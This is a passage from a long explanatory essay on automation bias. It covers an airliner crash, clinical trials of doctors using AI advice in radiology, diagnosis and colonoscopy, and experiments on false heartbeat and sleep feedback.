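Even then the crew could have saved the aircraft. In simulator tests, crews who applied full thrust immediately could keep flying. On the flight, the thrust levers moved forward at once, probably pushed by the first officer, but the captain took over the controls and the autothrottle, still active, pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust. By then the wings had stalled, and a 737 needs 500 to 800 feet to recover from a stall.

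This was closer to an omission error than a commission error, since no alarm warned of the loss of speed until very late. The display showed the speed throughout, and the Safety Board's main criticism is that nobody was watching it. The Board adds that under the airline's rules the captain should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet, because the checklist was unfinished and the engines were still at idle.

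Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written for the Board, puts more weight on what the crew had reason to believe. They knew that the left altimeter was faulty. Their training and manuals suggested that using the right-hand autopilot protected them from the fault, and did not mention that the autothrottle still depended on the left altimeter. The display showed "RETARD", as it does both in a normal descent and at touchdown. For 70 seconds the aircraft did what they wanted. After that, they had to notice that something was not happening, which is much harder than noticing a change. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on this type of aircraft, and Dekker objects to advice that amounts to telling pilots to watch the machine more closely.

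Both accounts can be right. Dekker explains why nobody was looking for a fault, but the crew didn't need to understand the fault to see that they were flying too slowly. Neither account can establish complacency in the strict sense, because that would require knowing how often the pilots checked the speed and how often they should have.

After the crash, the Board learned of four similar incidents, and in all of them the crew switched off the autothrottle. However, those aircraft were already on the correct descent path in a stable approach, when the engines would not normally go to idle, so the fault was probably easier to spot.

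The same aircraft had two more failures in the two days before the crash. The pilots landed safely and did not report them, partly because they could not reproduce the problem on the ground. In the life-support experiment, seeing one failure made people check more carefully for the rest of the session. Without a report, only the pilots who saw the failure can learn from it. Boeing had reviewed two such incidents in 2004 and concluded that they did not pose a safety problem, in part because pilots would have enough warning to step in. That reasoning depended on pilots catching a rare failure at a busy moment, in a system that normally worked.

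### Is "bias" the right word?

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers were too quick to accuse people of complacency. Nobody can watch everything at once, so a sensible operator gives less attention to equipment that rarely fails and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it does. To show that an operator missed a failure through complacency, researchers must first work out how often the operator should have been checking.

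The basic calculation is short. Suppose a check always catches an error. Then it is worth making when

chance that the aid is wrong × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

Suppose an aid is wrong once in 1,000 times. If a missed error is as bad as having to do 200 checks, the expected harm from skipping a check equals 0.2 of a check, and checking is not worth the effort. If a missed error is as bad as having to do 100,000 checks, the expected harm equals 100 checks, and the operator should check every time. In the first case, a rational person would follow every wrong recommendation the aid made, and researchers who ended an experiment at the aid's first failure would classify that person as biased.

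Some of the behavior seen in the laboratory looks quite rational by this standard. In the first life-support experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were merely useful but still opened more than 93% of those they needed, which is an efficient way to work. The Illinois undergraduates had less of an excuse, since they knew the gauges were never wrong and could have checked one at a glance. But they had volunteered for course credit and a wrong button press hurt nobody, so they may not have thought the glance was worth the trouble, an excuse that a pilot with passengers doesn't have.

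The argument that relying on automation is rational because it saves effort fails for people who look at the evidence without taking it in. They have already spent the time and clicks on checking, and gain nothing from it. The argument also fails for the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that were never there, because saving effort does not require a false memory. "Bias" seems a fair word for those cases, and for ignoring decisive, easily checked evidence when a lot is at stake, but it is a poor word for a single missed failure by someone whose policy of relying on the aid was sound.

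The argument also applies to the runner and her sleep score. Students in the founding experiment had perfect gauges on the same screen as the aid, whereas she has only her feeling of being rested. A commission error is therefore much weaker evidence about her judgement than about theirs. And because she can't check her scores, she may never have the kind of experience that made the engineering students more careful.

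### Does the same happen with modern AI?

Most of the classic experiments used aids that gave a short warning or picked from a fixed list of faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence that automation bias persists when people make decisions with AI, including in medical diagnosis. It also reports that the size and persistence of the effect appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result. A single figure for how much people over-rely on AI would therefore not mean much.

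The problem may be worse with AI than with older systems because, as *What is Human in Judgment?* points out, AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false statements rather than obvious breakdowns that would alert the user. If failures are hard to recognise, people can use a system for months without knowingly seeing one. The Safety Report adds that early interactions with a system strongly shape how people use it later, so someone whose first few answers seemed good could settle into light checking, whether or not those answers were correct.

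Researchers have also become stricter about what counts as automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure that counts only cases in which a person first makes a correct judgement alone and then abandons it for the machine's wrong one. A simple count of wrong answers would also include people who would have been wrong without the machine. The stricter measure requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, and someone who opens a sleep app on waking usually hasn't committed to a judgement of how they slept.

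People also reject good AI advice. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, places automation bias at one end of a spectrum and "algorithm aversion", the tendency to distrust an algorithm even after seeing that it performs better, at the other. A single spectrum is probably too simple. Skitka's students underestimated the aid's reliability, a mild form of distrust, yet most of them still followed its instructions when the gauges showed that it was wrong.

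## Clinicians who read cases with a machine's advice

Doctors train for years to make judgements that AI systems are now built to make for them, and a biopsy or the later course of an illness often shows whether the doctor or the system was right. If experienced doctors still accept a machine's wrong advice, inexperience can't be the whole explanation for automation bias. But if they do better with the machine's help, that counts in favour of deference.

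### Suggestions that were wrong on purpose

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

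| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the images that had a wrong suggestion.

The drop in each row is probably larger than the harm done by the wrong advice. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have scored alone. Their unaided scores would probably have fallen between the two columns, because correct suggestions would have raised them and wrong ones lowered them. A wrong category can also be just one step off on the scale rather than a missed cancer.

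In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in weakened artery walls), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers found nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, the unchanged result among the most experienced could be due to one or two individuals.

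Doctors can also make mistakes when the AI marks nothing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at those cases less often and for less time. They seem to have searched less, unlike some of Manzey's engineering students, who opened the right readings but failed to take them in.

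Written advice from a language model can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

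The physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group still received sound advice on three cases. If they did as well as the first group on those three, their reasoning scores were about 23 points lower on the three with errors.

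Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the AI training course, so the trial can't show how untrained physicians would have done. Training may have reduced the damage from bad advice without preventing it, and Qazi has since tested warning cues as a further safeguard. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

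### Planted errors and ordinary ones

Planting errors lets researchers establish cause. Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned which physicians got the altered recommendations, so the alterations probably caused those physicians' lower scores. But such experiments can't show how much harm occurs in ordinary practice, because the researchers choose how often the machine is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their study, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases. Mistakes in these two studies also couldn't harm patients.

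Rarer errors should do less harm in total, so these experiments could overstate that harm. But they may also understate how readily a doctor accepts a rare mistake, because Dratsch's radiologists had a dozen chances to notice a failure, whereas a radiologist whose system has seemed right for months has less reason to stay alert.

Errors can also be common in real use. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, which made this pattern hard for them to notice.

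Planted errors may also occur on different cases from the errors a real system makes. An experimenter can give wrong advice on an easy case that the doctor would have got right alone, whereas a real system probably errs more on hard cases, which the doctor might have got wrong anyway.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied an assistant's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations the assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the others it generated them without showing them to the doctors.

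When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of consultations if they could see its suggestions, and in 38.8% if they couldn't. Because doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestions, not every match can be counted as automation bias. The suggestions account for at most the difference of about 17 percentage points, and even that could be due to chance.

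The assistant also helped doctors find the right diagnosis. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison gave the assistant an advantage, because doctors working without it weren't allowed to look anything up. The company that makes the assistant is also listed among the study's author affiliations.

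### Benefits in real clinics

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Sánchez adds that AI cut the reading workload by about 44%.

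The trial also provides evidence about omission errors. If radiologists had been less careful when the AI found nothing, more cancers should have been diagnosed after an all-clear. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 of these "interval cancers" per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but at the usual 95% confidence level the results rule out an increase of more than 18%.

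The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs more care. This figure is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. Using the detection rates that Sánchez gives, 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, the calculation is

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 0.80
without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 0.74

Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, and little from the 0.2 fewer per 1,000 that appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. However, the improvement was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to where they began, which more often raise concerns about overdiagnosis.

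These results are compatible with Dratsch's. The Swedish radiologists may well have made some errors by following the AI, but the trial compared overall results, which were better with AI.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs of deference in doctors' notes. Their trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first described their problem to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot without staff help and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it.

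Tao and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than chance, which they took as compelling evidence that the doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's output. The result is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against influence, because a doctor who accepted the chatbot's diagnosis and wrote it up in the usual way might leave nothing for a classifier to detect.

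The doctors' notes substantially agreed with the chatbot on 66.7% of diagnoses. Open disagreement was rare, and in most of the remaining cases the doctor had written nothing to compare. When both were right, they would have agreed even without influence. To separate such agreement from influence, the researchers would have needed hidden chatbot reports for the comparison patients, like the background suggestions in the Spanish study. The doctors' opinions suggest some influence. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for making decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

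### When the model is better than the doctor

On some tests, AI systems now do much better than doctors working without them. King and Nori (*The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate for a group of experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (*AI vs doctors*, 2025) objected that the group had only 21 physicians, who could not consult textbooks or colleagues as they would in practice.

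OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases, in a *Science* study summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). epocrates advises doctors to treat such models as a source of second opinions until prospective studies have tested them.

Doctors with such a model don't always do better than either would alone. In a trial Sánchez describes, fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have dismissed good answers, and others may have asked poor questions and never seen a good answer. The trial didn't distinguish between these explanations.

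A doctor's correction helps if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and does harm if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the model is right with probability p. The doctor spoils a fraction h of its right answers and repairs a fraction c of its wrong ones. The final accuracy is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)c

and this is lower than the model's own accuracy whenever

c / h < p / (1 − p)

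For a model that is right 85% of the time, p / (1 − p) is about 5.7, so the doctor must be almost six times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, or the corrections will lower accuracy. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the figure is 19. A doctor whose corrections used to raise accuracy can therefore start to lower it simply because the model has improved.

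In Dratsch's experiment, someone who copied every suggestion in the 40-image set would have rated 70% of the images correctly. Weighting the radiologists' averages by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions gives overall scores of about 62% for the inexperienced, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. On average, the inexperienced radiologists corrected between two and three wrong suggestions but rejected between five and six right ones. Although the experiment is evidence that radiologists defer too much, the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups would have scored higher on average by deferring every time.

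A doctor who is much less accurate than the model overall can still improve on it when the doctor has information the model lacks. For example, the patient may look far sicker than the record indicates, or the record may contain a mistake. Without a reason like that, a doctor who disagrees with a more accurate model is probably wrong. The consequences of a mistake also matter. Adding a cheap blood test that the model rates as unnecessary can be sensible even if the test usually finds nothing, but a doctor needs much stronger grounds to dismiss a warning of a heart attack.

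People may also struggle to tell whether a model has changed their minds for the better. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 medical students to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using an AI chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their rankings, but not whether the new rankings were better.

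### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors who use AI might also become worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In pooled results from 20 randomised trials, AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points. However, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI reduces bowel cancers or deaths.

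Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021. Once the clinics had AI, they switched it on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

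Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. But their study was observational, and the two periods it compared differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), argued that the sharp increase in workload might explain the result. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they were rushing.

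The results with the AI switched on give this objection some support. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had AI, although this difference could be due to chance. Hurried examinations, or patients with fewer adenomas, would lower detection both with and without AI. A loss of skill could also do this if the AI made up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favour that explanation, and suspect that the same loss of skill has led randomised trials to overstate the benefit of AI.

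The decline was also largest in the two clinics that started with the highest rates, one of which fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7%. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months even if nobody's skill changes, and the researchers acknowledge this possibility. The doctors found an average of about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy in both periods.

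In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed calling the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths might focus on exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about each growth. That could be a good trade-off while the AI is working, though the Polish study didn't measure whether doctors shifted their attention this way. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommended that doctors regularly practise with the AI switched off. The Polish team replied to this and other letters, describing its work as hypothesis-generating.

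The main follow-up came from Norway in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' rate was clearly higher with AI than before it, but their rate after its removal was not detectably different from their starting rate.

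A loss as large as Poland's looks unlikely in Norway. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. In Norway, experienced doctors' odds of finding a larger polyp were 7% lower after AI was removed, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. But the two studies measured different things, and a decline limited to very small growths would not appear in the Norwegian figures. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did not measurably benefit from AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout the study, which could hide a loss.

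Pedersen and colleagues suggest another difference. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Lower vigilance might last only while a doctor is used to having help.

A Japanese study complicates that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports three years of results from a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. The doctors worked both with and without it, much as in Poland, yet their unaided detection did not decline. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and the patients may not have been fully comparable. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in the group examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team attributes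 this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients.

A temporary lapse would be easier to reverse than a lasting loss of skill, but it could still harm patients in a clinic where doctors have AI only on some days. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure the same doctors' unaided work during a period when they use AI on other days and again after they stop using it, and compare the results with those of doctors who never had AI.

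## How a reading changes what a person feels

A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion changes her rating of an image, but nothing in her own body has to change. The runner also came to feel tired after seeing her score. It isn't obvious that a number on a screen can change a feeling, since pilots with the leans can read that their wings are level, and fly accordingly, while still feeling tilted.

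Experimenters study the effect of a reading by giving people false feedback. A false reading could change what people report, what they feel, the state of their bodies or how well they perform a task. Few experiments measure all of these, and a change in one is weak evidence of a change in another.

### A feeling as an estimate

According to one influential theory, called interoceptive inference, a bodily feeling is an estimate. The brain forms it by combining noisy signals from the muscles, heart and lungs with expectations and outside information, such as the sight of a steep hill. On this view, two people with the same internal signals can feel different levels of tiredness because they expect different things.

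How much each source counts depends on its precision, which Harris, O’Malley and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science*, define as the inverse of its variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a source's errors scatter. Suppose there are two sources, the body and a device, whose errors are independent and average out to zero. The best estimate is then

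estimate = (B / σB² + D / σD²) / (1 / σB² + 1 / σD²)

Here B is the estimate from bodily signals alone, D is the device's reading, and σB and σD are the standard deviations of their errors. An expectation can enter the sum the same way, as a third source.

For example, a woman's bodily signals suggest a fatigue of 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. Her watch shows 3, and she believes that its standard deviation is 1. The body gets a weight of 1/4 and the watch a weight of 1, so her estimate is

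(6 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / (0.25 + 1) = 3.6

But suppose the watch is much less precise than she thinks, with a standard deviation of 4. Its weight should be 1/16, and the right estimate is

(6 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 5.4

She combined the two sources correctly given what she believed about the watch, but she overestimated its accuracy. Giving the watch 80% of the weight leads to a typical error of about 3.2 points. If she ignored the watch, she would have only the body's typical error of 2 points, and the correct weights would reduce that to about 1.8. With a watch this poor, she can lose much more by trusting it too much than she can gain by weighting it correctly.

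This calculation assumes that fatigue has a true value, such as how much her capacity for exercise has fallen. If fatigue means only how tired she feels, then a woman who feels 3.6 is less tired, and reading the watch has helped her, at least until she plans her training around that number.

The rule is a model, and nobody has shown that it explains every bodily feeling. Harris and colleagues describe extensive support for it in research on movement and the external senses, but the evidence for signals from inside the body is thinner. *Moving from isolation to integration* still only hypothesizes that internal signals count for less than other senses, and that expectations matter more than the signals when the body is at rest.

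A pilot with the leans can keep feeling tilted despite trusting the instruments. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that the more precise signal determines what a person feels, which predicts that the feeling should soon stop. A number that someone has to read and interpret may change their judgement about the body without changing the sensation. Fatigue is a vaguer sensation than tilt, so a reading may change it more easily, but this needs separate evidence.

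### False heartbeats during exercise

Earlier experiments had used false heart rates to influence emotional judgements. Iodice, Porciello and colleagues (2019), in *When your heartbeats cheat your brain*, tried to change how hard exercise felt.

Eighteen men aged 20 to 26 pedalled an exercise bike for a minute at each of several intensities and rated their effort on a scale from 6 to 20. An hour later they pedalled again while headphones played what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound actually reproduced their heart rate from the first session, either at the same intensity or at the next one up or down.

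Hearing a heartbeat faster than their own raised the men's effort ratings at four of the five intensities, and the increase at the lowest intensity narrowly missed significance. Hearing a slower heartbeat did not significantly lower the ratings at any intensity, although there was a hint of a reduction at the highest. Ratings were similar whether the men heard a heartbeat that matched their own or heard nothing, so the sound alone made no detectable difference. Their real heart rates did not detectably change either, so the extra effort they reported did not come from a faster heart.

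The inverse-variance rule doesn't predict this pattern. If people give the sound a fixed weight, a heart rate one step too slow should lower felt effort about as much as a rate one step too fast raises it. Iodice and colleagues suggest that the brain avoids underestimating effort because that could be dangerous during exercise. But a constant safety margin wouldn't explain the result, because it would add the same amount to every rating and leave the two shifts equal. People would have to give less weight to reassuring heartbeats than to alarming ones. They may well do so, but that is an addition to the rule. Iodice and colleagues themselves say the idea that the brain weights such signals optimally is speculative.

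In a later experiment, *What I see and what I feel*, Mouatt, Smith and colleagues (2023) had 20 people cycle in virtual reality along a road that looked flat, uphill or downhill, while the resistance and pedalling rate stayed the same. They expected the uphill road to make cycling feel easier, because riders would prepare for a climb and meet no extra resistance, and the downhill road to make it feel harder.

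The downhill road made people feel slightly worse, by about 0.2 points on a scale from −5 to +5, but the uphill road did not significantly improve how they felt. The effect on perceived exertion depended on how well people had done on a heartbeat counting task. High scorers found the downhill road harder than the flat one. Low scorers, whose ratings shifted more, found both the uphill and downhill roads easier than the flat one.

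The larger shifts among low scorers fit the idea that people with less precise bodily signals rely more on what they see. But counting scores may partly reflect good guessing. And one of the two shifts among low scorers, finding the downhill ride easier, was the opposite of what Mouatt and colleagues had predicted.

Under the simple averaging rule, seeing a climb should raise felt effort, as a fast heartbeat does. Mouatt and colleagues started from the same family of theories but predicted that it would lower felt effort, because of the contrast with what the rider expected. If a theory can explain either result, finding one of them gives it little support unless researchers specify in advance when each should occur.

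In a search up to November 2025, Harris and colleagues found 20 sport and exercise studies built on these theories. They judged that 18 of the studies supported the theories, but noted that researchers had seldom tested the theories against rival explanations. Only the experiments by Iodice and Mouatt dealt with bodily feelings during exercise, and neither repeats the other. The false heartbeat result still rests mainly on evidence from 18 young men, although the search would have missed a replication that didn't use the theories' vocabulary.

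### False heartbeats before a shock

The closest parallel is a study of pain. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, Parrotta, Bach and colleagues gave 34 people electric shocks after playing them a minute of heartbeats that the participants believed were their own. They rated the same shocks as more intense and more unpleasant after faster heartbeats than after slower ones. The average rise in intensity was 0.57 of the standard deviation of people's individual changes, a moderate effect. As with the cyclists, slower heartbeats had no detectable effect compared with heartbeats at the person's own rate.

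In this experiment, people's real heart rates also changed, slowing slightly while they listened to the faster, false heartbeats. The heart commonly slows when a person is waiting for something unpleasant and speeds up once the pain arrives. The false reading seems to have made people expect a worse shock, and their bodies prepare for one.

Parrotta and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 29 other people, replacing the heartbeat with a knocking sound, which they described as unrelated to the heart. Compared with slower knocking, faster knocking did not raise pain ratings or slow the heart. They concluded that the effect depends on people taking the sound as information about their own bodies.

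One reviewer for the journal *eLife* objected that films use a racing heartbeat to signal danger, so the sound might make people nervous whether or not they think it is theirs. Another pointed out that participants may have ignored the knocking, and that the effects were larger in the early trials, as they would be if the sound had startled people at first and then become familiar. Parrotta and colleagues replied that general arousal should have sped the heart up, not slowed it.

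That reply deals with arousal better than with danger, because a sound that people took as a warning could also slow the heart while they waited for the shock. The difference between the two groups is also weakly supported, since it only just reached significance for pain intensity (p = 0.044) and did not reach it for unpleasantness (p = 0.098). A better control would play the same heartbeats but tell half the participants they were hearing someone else's.

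Expecting pain also seems to change how people perceive their heartbeat. In *Heart Is Deceitful Above All Things* (2024), people who expected pain reported a faster heartbeat when their heart rate had not risen. But an expectation that changes one sensation needn't affect the rest of bodily perception. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Generalize From Pain to Interoceptive Abilities*, a preregistered study, found that a sham treatment for pain did not change people's interoceptive accuracy or how they rated their own bodily awareness.

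### False reports of a night's sleep

*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (Gavriloff and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment closest to the runner's morning. The researchers gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that recorded movement and collected diary entries. When the participants got up, the watch showed them invented feedback on their sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep. The researchers randomly assigned each person good or bad feedback.

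Participants rated their symptoms just before the feedback, at noon, at three o'clock and in the laboratory that evening. In the evening, those given bad news rated themselves 0.79 standard deviations less alert than those given good news, and 0.55 standard deviations sleepier and more fatigued. Between getting up and noon, mood and alertness had also improved more in the good-news group. No group received neutral feedback, so the differences could reflect harm from bad news, benefit from good news or both.

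The two groups differed by only 0.12 standard deviations on a test of vigilance. They also didn't differ significantly in how strongly sleep-related material drew their attention. The feedback seems to have changed how people rated their day more than how well they could function. With groups this small, though, the 95% confidence interval for the vigilance difference runs from about −0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, so a moderate loss of vigilance remains possible.

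People with insomnia already worry about sleep and may be unusually sensitive to bad news about it. For *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) recruited 54 self-described good sleepers at Northumbria University and through social media. After keeping a sleep diary for a week, each person received an email with a sleep score, presented as calculated from their diary. The score was either 92 out of 100, with a smiling face, or 22 out of 100, with an unhappy one.

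Among the 46 people with complete data, the bad score had no detectable effect on how active their minds were at bedtime, how anxious they felt or how well they said they slept over the following week. This doesn't contradict the insomnia study, because Robson and colleagues did not ask about daytime tiredness. Their experiment was also small. With 46 people split into two groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger, though repeated measurements can make smaller differences detectable.

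The source of the score may matter as well. A watch appears to provide information about the night that the sleeper doesn't have, whereas a diary score is calculated only from what the sleeper wrote. Under the inverse-variance rule, a reading that adds no independent information deserves no extra weight. Someone who recorded a good week and then received a bad score could reasonably conclude that the formula was broken. Robson and colleagues suggest that people might find a score from a movement sensor more believable, and that a single bad score may not be enough to disturb a healthy sleeper.

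### Test scores after an invented bad night

Other experimenters have reported that false feedback about sleep changes performance. Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, gave 50 students a short lesson saying that people whose sleep is less than 20% REM tend to do worse on tests of learning and memory. They also told the students that a new technique could measure how much REM sleep they had had the night before. The students wore electrodes, watched their own brainwaves on a screen and saw the experimenter calculate a result on a fake spreadsheet. The result was 16.2% for some students and 28.7% for others.

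The students then took a test in which they heard a digit every 1.6 seconds and had to add each one to the digit before it. Those with the "bad" result averaged 22.1 correct answers out of 50, and those with the "good" result averaged 34.8. How deeply the students said they had slept did not predict their scores.

That gap is about two standard deviations, a very large effect for a made-up percentage. The experimenter knew which result each student had received and may have influenced how the students performed. In a second experiment, a different person gave the tests without knowing the students' results, and the gap on the same test shrank to about six points, or 0.8 standard deviations. Only 56 of the 114 students in this experiment received a false result.

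The second experiment added three other tests. Students with the good result produced more words beginning with given letters, averaging 51.0 against 43.9. Draganich and Erdal had expected no difference in remembering strings of digits, because lost sleep seldom affects it, and they found no significant one. They also found no significant difference in matching symbols to numbers, where they had expected an effect.

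The remaining 58 students received no false result. They were included to test for demand effects, which occur when participants work out what an experimenter expects and behave accordingly. Draganich and Erdal found that the students' ratings of their own sleep did not significantly predict their scores, and concluded that demand effects had not played a significant role.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The students who might have felt a demand were those told that they had slept poorly and that poor sleepers do badly. Unlike the control students, they had an excuse to give up on a hard, unpleasant test. Draganich and Erdal acknowledge that bad news could lower scores by reducing motivation or increasing anxiety. Either could happen without making anyone feel sleepier, and the experiments did not measure how sleepy the students felt after the news.

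In *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance*, Rahman and colleagues (2020) used altered clocks to mislead people about how long they had slept. Sixteen healthy people spent eight hours in bed one night and five the next, with clocks that ran fast, slow or normally. People reacted faster after five hours in bed if they believed it had been eight, and more slowly after eight hours if they believed it had been five.

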